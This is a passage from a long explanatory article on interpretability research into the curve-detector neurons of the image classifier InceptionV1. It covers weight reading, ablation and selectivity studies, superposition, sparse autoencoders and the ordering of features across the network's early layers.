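Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve. This inhibition is useful because each early detector also responds weakly to curves facing the wrong way. Suppose an upward arc gives 10 in the upward detector and 3 in the downward one, and a downward arc gives the reverse. With weights of 4 and −2, the upward arc contributes 40 − 6 = 34 at each position and the downward arc contributes 12 − 20 = −8. This inhibition probably explains why the detectors in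 mixed3b lack the weak second response that those in mixed3a show. It would also explain why photographs of curves facing the wrong way push neuron 379 so far below zero.

The weights rotate with the neuron's preferred orientation, so someone who has read one detector's weights can rotate them to predict those of the other nine. Shah estimates that this kind of symmetry reduces how much one has to understand by a factor of about 50.

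### What this reading leaves out

The 5×5 grids are not stored in the network in this form. A set of 1×1 filters first mixes the 256 neurons of mixed3a into a smaller number of channels, and the 5×5 filters then use those channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which, as they acknowledge, ignores the ReLU between them. If uᵢ is the weight from neuron i to one of these channels and v the weight from that channel to the curve detector, they read the connection as v·uᵢ, but the channel's real contribution is

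v · max(Σᵢ uᵢaᵢ + b, 0).

Suppose v is 2, b is 0, and the channel has a u of 1 from a curve neuron and −1 from a texture neuron. If their activations are 3 and 5, the multiplied weights give 6 − 10 = −4, but in the network the channel's input is 3 − 5 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The texture can therefore cancel the curve's contribution through this channel, but it can't push the detector below zero. A channel with a positive u from the texture neuron and a negative v could push it below zero. The multiplied weight would again be −2, so the grid does not distinguish the two cases. For curves facing the wrong way, the strongly negative values in photographs show that the inhibition is real.

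Reading the weights also concentrates on the large ones. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them of a second cause of activation, but each detector has 6,400 weights from mixed3a, and small ones can add up. If 100 of them were 1 and the other 6,300 were 0.02, the large weights would total 100 and the small ones 126. Small weights normally have different signs and partly cancel, but an image that happened to activate mostly the inputs with positive weights could excite the neuron without containing a curve. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests the importance of large weights. It ranks every weight in a network by size, divides the ranking into intervals, and measures how much of the network's accuracy each interval accounts for, partly by removing weights and retraining.

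### Building a curve detector by hand

If the account of the circuit is correct, someone should be able to write the weights from it. Olah did so with a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) presents an expanded version. According to Shah, the weights were set without looking at the original network, and the result has about 50,000 parameters. A short program can set that many because most follow from a few rules repeated at different angles and positions.

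The group showed the hand-built and learned detectors the same drawn curves, like those it had used to test neuron 379. Both sets responded in roughly the same way across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the learned detectors, though, the hand-built ones were not robust to changes in colour and texture.

The match is good evidence that the explanation includes every step needed to detect a drawn curve. Nobody could have chosen 50,000 numbers from a vague account of "edges combining into curves", and an account with a missing step would probably have produced neurons with the wrong tuning. The person choosing the numbers had studied the learned neurons closely, so he knew what he was aiming for, but he could not copy whatever their small weights contribute.

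The match does not prove that InceptionV1 detects curves in the same way as the copy, since two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. The evidence for a shared method comes from the learned weights. The match is also weak evidence that the learned neurons respond only to curves. A learned neuron might respond to some kind of fur through weights that nobody thought to include in the copy, and the two neurons would still agree on every drawn arc. Photographs on which they disagreed would be more informative.

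The failure on colour and texture is useful for the same reason. The hand-written rules leave out something that lets the learned network's curve detectors work on photographs of very different surfaces. They reproduce the geometry of curve detection much better than this ability to generalise.

### How later neurons use curves

The weights from curve detectors to later neurons provide a further check. A neuron that detects circles should have positive weights from upward-bulging curves at the top of its window, left-bulging curves on the left, and so on around the circle. If each curve bulged towards the centre instead, the curves would form a different shape, which other neurons detect. Olah and colleagues found that the detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature pass this check.

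A neuron in a later layer can look like a curve detector when another description fits it better. Neuron 406 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, responds to upward-facing curves but also to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so *Curve Detectors* describes it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The responses to the other two angles, which had looked like a failure of purity, make sense if the neuron detects the rim of a cup. However, this interpretation came after the results, and it would be more convincing if the neuron also responded to drawings of tilted circles.

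### Switching off one neuron at a time

Ablation tests whether a network needs a neuron by switching it off and counting the extra mistakes. DeepMind (2018) explains the reasoning in a summary of its own research: removing an important neuron should badly damage performance, and removing an unimportant one should make little difference. The research itself, by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons with an obvious preference for one category are more important than others. For each neuron, they calculated a class selectivity index,

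(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most and μ₂ its average for all the other categories. A neuron active only for cats scores 1, and one equally active for every category scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time in three networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or the images that activate them most, may be misleading.

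Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on two other networks but counted mistakes separately for each category. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50%. Even a loss of 50 percentage points in one of 365 categories lowers the overall figure by less than 0.14 points, so such a loss is easy to miss in an average over all categories.

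Removing a single neuron caused a drop of more than 10% in at least one category for more than half of the neurons in that layer. However, the worst of 365 results will look bad even if removing the neuron has no systematic effect. With 200 test images per category, randomly switching 3% of the answers between right and wrong would make the worst-hit category appear to lose three or four points. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of neurons. Removing single neurons did more damage to the worst-hit category than removing mixtures did, so picking the maximum does not fully explain the effect.

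In this study too, class selectivity predicted a neuron's effect on overall accuracy poorly, but it predicted the effect on the worst-hit category well, so the two papers are compatible. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives another reason to look at categories separately. Removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, another image classifier, lowered accuracy for most categories but raised it for some, and averaging across categories partly cancels the losses with these gains.

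Removing one neuron can also have little effect because others supply the same information. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given category. Removing five lowered that category's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number at random had a negligible effect.

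### Training networks without selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation can only show what happens when a network loses a neuron it has learned to rely on. It can't show whether the network needed to learn that kind of neuron in the first place. They instead changed the training, minimising

classification error − α × average selectivity.

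A negative α discourages class-selective neurons and a positive one encourages them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. For a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of about two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

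Selectivity might have only shifted from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations they could find, and selectivity had fallen in those too. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a summary by the same two researchers, adds that the less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to deliberately altered images.

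This is strong evidence that a network can classify images well without neurons devoted to single categories. It is consistent with the finding about the waterfall neuron, because a network trained in the ordinary way may depend on such a neuron even though a differently trained one would not need it.

### Why class selectivity is not curve selectivity

A curve detector would probably have a low class selectivity index, because arcs appear in photographs of cups, wheels, clocks and many other things. If its average activation were 3 for the category that activated it most and 2 for the others, the index would be (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. But the same formula applied to drawn arcs would give 1 if the neuron's activation were 10 at its preferred orientation and 0 at all others. Discouraging class selectivity during training would therefore do little to stop a network from learning curve detectors.

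Morcos and colleagues state that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it. Some of their findings fit the idea that curve detectors matter. In all three networks, removing neurons from early layers did more damage than removing them from later layers. Early layers also accounted for most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network, as one would expect if the most important early neurons detected general features such as edges and curves. However, nobody checked what those neurons detected, so this evidence is only suggestive.

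The most relevant evidence concerns simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation harmed classification more than removing those with a weak preference. Orientation preference is closer to curve detection than a preference for cats is, but edge detectors can have it too. *Shape or Texture* (2021) describes removing the neurons that carry the most information about shape in a ResNet-50. This harmed shape recognition more in a network trained on photographs repainted in other styles, where texture is a poor clue, than in one trained on ordinary photographs. How much a network needs its shape neurons thus seems to depend on its training images.

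Ablation studies from 2026 mostly choose neurons by their effect on a category. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) groups the neurons of ResNet-50 by their joint effects on its output. Removing 2% of the neurons in the groups most closely tied to "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy for that spider and left other categories largely unaffected. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each neuron and ranks the neurons by how strongly their images are concentrated on a cat's tail. With 70% of the neurons removed, the network's probability for the correct breed was 0.61 when the tail neurons were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the tail neurons were removed last. Both experiments show that particular neurons matter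 for particular categories, but neither singles out curve detectors.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to report how InceptionV1's accuracy changes when its curve detectors are switched off. *Curve Detectors* only mentions editing circuits to ablate a neuron's behaviour as one of the techniques that came out of the work. The closest result for this network is in Olah's slides, where removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify animals that face right.

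The experiment would take little compute. Researchers would have to switch off all ten main detectors together, since neighbouring orientations overlap, and compare the result with switching off ten other neurons in the same 5×5 branch. They should also list in advance the categories where they expect accuracy to fall, such as cups and wheels, because a loss of ten percentage points in each of 20 categories out of 1,000 would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

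Setting the neurons to zero seems the right way to switch them off. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, and the same may be true of curve detectors. Neuron 379 is inactive at about 89% of positions, so later layers usually receive zero from it. Fixing it at its average would amount to signalling a faint curve everywhere in the image.

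A large drop for cups and wheels would show that the network uses its curve detectors. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because other neurons also carry information about curves. Apart from the double curve detectors, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports curve features that no single neuron represents, and some of these would remain after the ten neurons were removed. InceptionV1 may still depend on individual neurons more than newer networks do. It predates batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each neuron's activations, and Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained without it were much more sensitive to having neurons removed.

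A stricter test would switch off only the detectors for one orientation and then rotate the test photographs. If the network relies on those detectors, it should make the most mistakes when the rim of a cup or the edge of a wheel is at that orientation.

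## When a single neuron is the wrong thing to inspect

The search for curve detectors so far rests on the assumption that if a layer detects something, one of its neurons will show it. Many neurons in InceptionV1 don't fit that assumption. Neuron 55 of mixed4e, a later layer, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to Olah and colleagues, the neuron's optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so it doesn't seem to be responding to a subtle property that all three share.

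A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. If one of those things is cat faces, the neuron would pass a test for causality, because cat faces do activate it, and fail only on purity, because other things activate it too. Polysemantic neurons also make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

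Olah and colleagues found a clue to why such neurons form. Mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no car neuron and spreads the feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so difficulty in telling them apart doesn't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues think this mixing, which they call superposition, saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, a later layer can still tell them apart.

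### Three features in two neurons

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons but has to store three features: brick, fur and curves. Brick activates only the first neuron, fur activates only the second, and curves activate both more weakly. Three neurons in the next layer recover the features from the two activations, n₁ and n₂.

| In the image | n₁ | n₂ | Brick: max(n₁ − n₂, 0) | Fur: max(n₂ − n₁, 0) | Curve: max(n₁ + n₂ − 10, 0) |
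|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A curve | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fur against brick | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The curve feature corresponds to a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and here the direction gives both neurons equal weight. The next layer can detect curves, but a researcher who looked only at the photographs that activate each neuron most strongly would find brick for one and fur for the other, and would conclude that the layer does not detect curves. Sampling photographs with moderate activations would reveal the curves in this example, because curves activate each neuron at 7 out of 10. In a larger layer even that might fail, because a feature of total strength 10 spread evenly over 100 neurons adds only 1 to each (100 × 1² = 10²).

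In the last row, a cat on a brick wall produces a false curve and hides both the fur and the brick, so the arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and found that the result depended on how rare the features were. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

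The example needs thresholds because a weighted sum without one cannot respond to curves while ignoring both brick and fur. Ignoring brick requires a weight of zero on the first neuron, and ignoring fur requires a weight of zero on the second, which leaves no response to curves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a more extreme case in which two rare features share one dimension. A readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in both, while the best linear readout recovers half. The survey therefore defines superposition by two conditions: the features' directions overlap, and a readout of a stated type recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. The claim that a layer contains curves is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the type of readout.

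Shi and colleagues also point out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores only fur and brick. Fur raises both neurons equally, while brick raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The first neuron responds to both features because their directions are rotated relative to the neurons, not because the layer has too few neurons. Adding the two neurons' values isolates fur, and subtracting the second from the first isolates brick.

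### Neurons against random directions

If features can lie along any direction, it is unclear why individual neurons should deserve attention at all. Christian Szegedy raised this doubt a year before he introduced InceptionV1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network had not trained on and found those that maximised

⟨φ(x), v⟩,

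the sum of the layer's activations φ(x) for image x, weighted by the direction v. With a weight of 1 for one neuron and 0 for the others, this is the usual search for a neuron's strongest images. They repeated the search with random weights. For handwritten digits, one neuron's images shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's images shared a loop at the lower left. The results for AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, looked much the same. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that in the high layers the whole space of activations carries the meaning, and that single neurons are no better than random mixtures for inspecting it.

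The weakness of this experiment is that it relied on judging the images by eye. The later experiments on BERT showed that people see patterns in arbitrary mixtures of neurons as readily as in single neurons, so random directions would probably have looked meaningful even if single neurons were special.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. For each neuron, they marked the regions of an image where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They compared these regions with hand-drawn outlines of about 1,200 concepts, and scored each match by dividing the overlap by the union. A neuron counted as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of each one's area.

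They then rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. If f(x) is the list of its 256 activations, the rotated layer is

r = Q f(x),

where Q is a random rotation, so each of the 256 new values is a mixture of all the neurons. The rest of the network can undo the rotation before doing anything else, so it classifies every image exactly as before. If neurons were no better than random directions, the number of concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same. It fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller falls. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both of the networks it tests.

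This is much better evidence than the earlier comparison, and the lenient threshold doesn't undermine it because the same threshold applied to neurons and mixtures. But the result depends on the list of concepts, which covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours but not simple shapes, so a neuron that detected arcs perfectly might not count as a detector of anything. Both experiments also concentrated on layers near the end of a network.

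Elhage and colleagues suggest that training favors aligning features with individual neurons, rather than with other directions, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Superposition works against this alignment. On this account, some layers would have many clean neurons and others few, and their examples of layers with many include the early layers of InceptionV1. The rotation experiment fits this account, but it compares neurons only with random directions. A carefully chosen mixture of neurons might match a feature better than any single neuron does, and finding such mixtures requires a different method.

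### Searching for directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied it to the five early layers. If x is the list of activations at one position in an image, the autoencoder approximates it by

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

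where each dᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ(x) is its strength for this input, which cannot be negative, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, which grows with the total strength of the directions in use. The length ‖dᵢ‖ is there so that the autoencoder can't avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

The example of two neurons that store three features shows why this can work. The autoencoder could describe a curve, (7, 7), as 7 units of the brick direction plus 7 of the fur direction, a total of 14. If it has also learned a direction of length 1 halfway between them, it can describe the same activations as 9.9 units of that direction. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is smaller for the second, so curves get their own direction. However, the autoencoder would describe equal amounts of fur and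 brick in the same way, so it can separate the features only if fur and brick rarely occur together in equal amounts.

Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so she chose positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. Each autoencoder processed about five billion lists of activations. There were twice as many directions as neurons for conv2d0, four times as many for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many for the last two layers. To save computation, she used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. The 5×5 branch has 96 neurons, so its autoencoder had 768 directions.

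To interpret the features, she used optimised images and photographs drawn from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's highest activation. One feature in conv2d1 responds to gradual changes in brightness. The OpenAI group had tried and failed to classify neuron 44, which contributes most to this feature. The autoencoder splits the neuron into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex edge filters. In mixed3b, it splits a neuron that responds most to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

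### The missing curves

Gorton repeated the OpenAI group's curve test, which uses drawn arcs, on features in mixed3b. Some features closely match the known curve neurons. Others respond at orientations where no curve neuron does, filling several gaps the group had found. The layer therefore covers the range of orientations better than its ten main curve detectors do.

The new features are combinations of neuron activations, so the neurons must already have contained the information about the missing orientations. Some of that information may come from the double curve detectors, such as neuron 359 of mixed3b. The autoencoder splits this neuron mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and a third that responds to both.

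Gorton suspected that the third feature, the double-curve one, was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports her suspicion, because if the two curves usually appeared together, one direction for the pair would incur a smaller penalty than two separate ones, and a heavier penalty should have strengthened the double-curve feature. But she shows this for only one neuron at three penalty settings, and the double-curve feature weakened without disappearing. Also, no penalty setting is known to be correct.

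She calls the paper a very early report. She thinks its examples are representative but does not try to show this systematically, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the polysemantic neurons in early layers would split this neatly.

She had also assumed that each feature would stay within a single branch, the one with the most suitable filter size, but revised this after training an autoencoder on all of mixed3b. No feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated had about 80% of its positive weight there, and others had almost none. The concentrated features were disproportionately curve detectors, which fits the finding that all 30 curve-related neurons are in that branch. The features she had already found remain valid, but autoencoders trained on one branch miss whatever the others contribute. Searching the 5×5 branch is therefore a good way to find curve neurons,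 but it gives an incomplete picture of the features that detect curves.

### One block for every orientation

A sparse autoencoder gives every feature a single direction and a single strength. This suits a feature that varies only in strength, but a curve also has an orientation, which varies continuously. Suppose the layer stores a curve at angle θ as the point (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ), so that all orientations together form a circle. If the autoencoder describes each point by its nearest direction, then with five evenly spaced directions it misses up to 35% of a point's squared length, compared with up to 10% with ten directions and up to about 2% with twenty. The number of "curve detectors" it finds would then depend on how many directions it has, even though the circle stays the same.

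Fel and colleagues avoid this by grouping directions into blocks, which the method switches on or off as a unit. When a block is on, it can combine its directions in any positive or negative amounts. Two directions are enough for the circle, because the length of their combination gives the curve's strength and the angle gives its orientation. The method approximates the activations by a sum over blocks and keeps only the few blocks whose combinations are longest, so it limits how many blocks are in use without limiting the combinations within each one.

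They trained such a model on InceptionV1 with 16 directions in each block, far more than a circle needs. A single block was active for drawn curves at every orientation, with no gaps. Fel and colleagues then turned a curve through 360° and recorded how the block's contribution, m(θ), changed. Since it returns to its starting point after a full turn, they could write it as a sum of periodic components,

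m(θ) = c + Σₖ (uₖ cos kθ + vₖ sin kθ),

where c is constant, uₖ and vₖ are directions within the block, and component k repeats k times in a full turn.

| Component | Repeats every | Share of variance | A curve and its upside-down version give |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 360° | 59% | Opposite values |
| Second | 180° | 18% | The same value |
| Third | 120° | 12% | Opposite values |

The three together account for 89% of the variance. A neuron that took equal amounts of each, cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ, would have a value of 3 at its preferred orientation, 0 for curves 45° away and −1 for a curve facing the opposite way. Neuron 379 showed roughly this pattern on photographs. Shifting the angle gives a neuron with a different preferred orientation, so one block could in principle supply a family of curve detectors. Fel and colleagues also use the second component to explain why some families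 of curve neurons respond similarly to a curve and its upside-down version.

Any response to a changing angle can be written as a sum of periodic components, so finding some variance in the second and third proves little. As a null baseline, Fel and colleagues kept the first component of the layer's response to the curves, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total energy, and fed the result through the same trained block. The second and third components each had about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for the real curves. For the real curves, their shares were even higher before the block processed the layer's response, at 25.9% and 16.8%, so the block did not create these components.

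Comparison with the baseline rules out noise but not separate curve detectors. The noise varies randomly from each of the 1,800 tested orientations to the next, which spreads its energy over hundreds of components. An ordinary curve detector's tuning curve is a smooth bump, which consists mostly of the first few components. Ten independent detectors of this kind would therefore beat the baseline easily.

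Fel and colleagues go further than claiming that a block can describe the curves. They argue that the neurons and the autoencoder's features are both a "fractured view" of one continuous representation, and that the large number of separate curve features comes from the method, not from the network. This is convincing for the autoencoder, which can only represent a circle by cutting it into pieces, but less so for the neurons. Training produced the neurons, each has its own weights and ReLU, and the next layer receives their activations whether or not anyone describes them as a block.

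The other evidence for blocks comes mostly from outside InceptionV1. On artificial data made of known circles, spheres and similar shapes, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder, but those data were built to match the assumption behind blocks. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did, which is an advantage, but the comparison did not cover InceptionV1. In an image generator, changing the values within a "pretzel" block changed the pretzels it drew. A similar intervention on the curve block would be a strong test. If someone moved its values to an orientation in one of the gaps, and later neurons responded as though the image contained a curve at that orientation, it would be much harder to regard the block as a mere summary of ten detectors.

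### What changes for the ten curve detectors

None of this work weakens the evidence that ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves. Drawn arcs activate them and their weights follow the shape of an arc, whether or not single neurons turn out to be the best unit for describing the layer. Gorton and Fel et al. each used these neurons as a known case to check a new method.

A researcher who samples a layer and finds no curve neuron learns something about its neurons but rather little about whether later layers can get information about curves from it. In mixed3b, the family of curve neurons has gaps, but the layer as a whole has few or none. Curve detectors make up about 2% of the layer's neurons, but that figure doesn't measure the share of its features that concern curves. Depending on the method, those features could be one block or dozens of directions.

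Switching off the ten detectors also looks less decisive as an experiment, because it would remove anything else these neurons help to represent. Subtracting the curve block's contribution from the layer's activations would be a useful companion test. If both removals impaired the recognition of cups and wheels by similar amounts, it would matter less whether the individual neurons or the curve block were the right unit to inspect.

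When researchers replace neurons with directions or blocks, however, they have to choose the number of directions, the penalty and the size of the blocks, and the results may depend on these choices. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) instead trains a model on the same layer to predict, from the activations for one image, the activations for 32 rotated and reflected copies of it. This suits curve detectors, which come in rotated families, but it assumes the symmetry that a researcher might have wanted to discover.

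Even the idea that features are directions is open to doubt. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive number can switch later neurons on or off, although the direction stays the same. In the example with two neurons, the curve readout is 4 for a curve at (7, 7) but 0 for one at half that strength, (3.5, 3.5).

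High scores alone don't settle these doubts. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures. Gorton tested her curve features with drawn arcs, which is better evidence than a general score, but she reports no comparison with a nearly random autoencoder. It would be worth checking how many gaps in orientation such an autoencoder fills, since even an arbitrary mixture of two curve neurons might respond to orientations between theirs.

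An autoencoder's features also still need interpreting. Researchers usually label them by looking at strongly activating photographs or optimised images, just as they did with neurons, as Zhou and colleagues note in their 2026 work on distributions of images. Photographs chosen by an activation cutoff tend to lie just above it, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them and make the feature appear to mean something else.

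## Whether the order of layers holds, in this network and in others

The most detailed work on curve neurons covers only one layer, mixed3b, so it can't show whether curves come after edges and before parts of objects. The OpenAI group made it possible to compare layers by cataloguing all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The group sorted the neurons into families after examining each neuron's optimised images, the photographs that activated it and its weights. The catalogue has no sampling error because it includes every neuron in those layers.

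### What the architecture forces

Part of the order could hardly have turned out differently. A neuron in conv2d0 computes a weighted sum of pixels, which limits what it can detect even within its 7-pixel patch. Let g be a plain grey patch and d a pattern added to it. For any weights w,

w·(g + d) + w·(g − d) = 2(w·g),

so if adding the pattern raises the neuron's value, subtracting it must lower the value by the same amount. If d is an edge, subtracting it swaps the bright and dark sides. No neuron in conv2d0 can therefore respond to both versions of an edge more strongly than to plain grey. If d is a colour, subtracting it gives the opposite colour, so no neuron in conv2d0 can respond to grey more strongly than to every colour.

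Two layers are enough for both tasks. Suppose one first-layer neuron computes max(R − G, 0), where R and G are the amounts of red and green, and another computes max(G − R, 0). A neuron in the next layer that computes max(5 − the sum of the two, 0) outputs 5 for grey and 0 for strong red or green. The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a work roughly this way. Almost all of their large weights are negative, so any colour switches them off.

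InceptionV1 has detectors of tiny curves in conv2d2, one layer before its black-and-white detectors, although most people would probably consider the absence of colour simpler than a curve. The layers follow an order of computation, which need not match what seems simple to a person.

Training might still have produced a network that doesn't fit the feature hierarchy, such as one with no curve detectors, or one whose head detectors rely only on colours and fur. The catalogue is mainly useful for checking whether this happened.

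### The first five layers

| Layer | Main kinds of neuron | Neurons that complicate the order |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges and colour contrasts | A few that are neither |
| conv2d1 | Edges, whichever side is bright; colour contrasts, with less dependence on position | Detectors of coarser patterns |
| conv2d2 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, one very small circle | Many detectors of texture and colour |
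| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, triangles | Eyes; black and white |
| mixed3b | Larger curves, circles, spirals, S-shapes, object boundaries | Small heads; colours; brightness gradients; many neurons without a clear category |

The first layer is the most uniform. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter's summary of the catalogue, puts 85% of that layer's filters, or about 54 of its 64 neurons, into two categories: edges or lines, and contrasting colours. These filters are messier than those in other networks' first layers, perhaps because the training signal reached the early layers of InceptionV1 only weakly. In conv2d2, the largest family of shapes is lines, with about 48 of 192 neurons, and mixed3b has more than a dozen categories.

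Lines and tiny curves first appear in the same layer, so lines don't come before curves. Whether curves come before parts of objects depends on which neurons count as curve detectors. The strict version of the hierarchy rules out parts before curves, and the earliest parts in the catalogue are eyes, in mixed3a. If the tiny curve detectors in conv2d2 count, curves come first. If only the larger ones in mixed3a count, curves and eyes first appear in the same layer, which the strict version allows. If only the ten main detectors in mixed3b count, eyes appear one layer before curves, and the strict version is false.

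The third standard seems too narrow, because the curve detectors in mixed3a resemble the main ones in most respects. There is also some doubt about the eyes, because the catalogue discusses them together with small circles, which the network builds from the previous layer's curves and tiny circle. A neuron that responds to any small disc is not really detecting a part of an animal. These labels also apply only to individual neurons. Counting features spread over several neurons, such as those in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, might put the first curve or the first eye in a different layer.

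The loose version, which is about where each kind of detector is most common, is plausible on this evidence. Edges and colours dominate conv2d0, lines make up a quarter of conv2d2, and the head detectors of mixed3b are crude. But the catalogue stops at mixed3b, so it doesn't show where detectors of parts are most common. Mixed3b also isn't a layer of curves in the way conv2d0 is a layer of edges and colours, since only about 6% of its neurons are related to curves.

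### Where the order blurs

Neurons that compare the colour at the centre of a patch with the colour around it appear in both conv2d2 and mixed3b, a later layer that also contains detectors of small heads. This is evidence against a hierarchy in which each layer replaces simple features with more complex ones, but it is consistent with one in which each layer keeps the simple features and adds more complex ones.

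Some intermediate features are also missing from the usual account. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes a family of neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of their patch and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected these neurons and at first found them confusing. They now think the neurons help find object boundaries, especially when the background is out of focus.

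In mixed3b, boundary detectors combine this cue with changes in colour. They respond to a change in colour or detail largely regardless of its direction, but their optimised images look like those of edge or curve detectors. A researcher who glanced at one might therefore label it an edge detector and conclude that the fifth layer still detects the same kind of feature as the first, even though the boundary detector needs the results of the layers in between.

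The end of the sequence is also unclear. Curve neurons occur in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. Neuron 406 of mixed4a, which responds to the rims of cups and pans, could count as a late curve detector, which would mean that shapes persist into a layer that also builds three-dimensional forms. It could also count as an early detector of part of an object, which would fit the hierarchy, with objects starting to take over from shapes. The OpenAI group prefers the second description but presents the neuron as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. It regards mixed4a as a transition in which the difference between an abstract shape and a real object becomes a judgement call.

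Many neurons in mixed3b fall into no family. Some seem to be an early step toward detecting a part of an animal, but they respond to too many other things to be called part detectors. If all of these counted as part detectors, the layer would seem much more advanced than if they counted as texture detectors.

### How far to trust the labels

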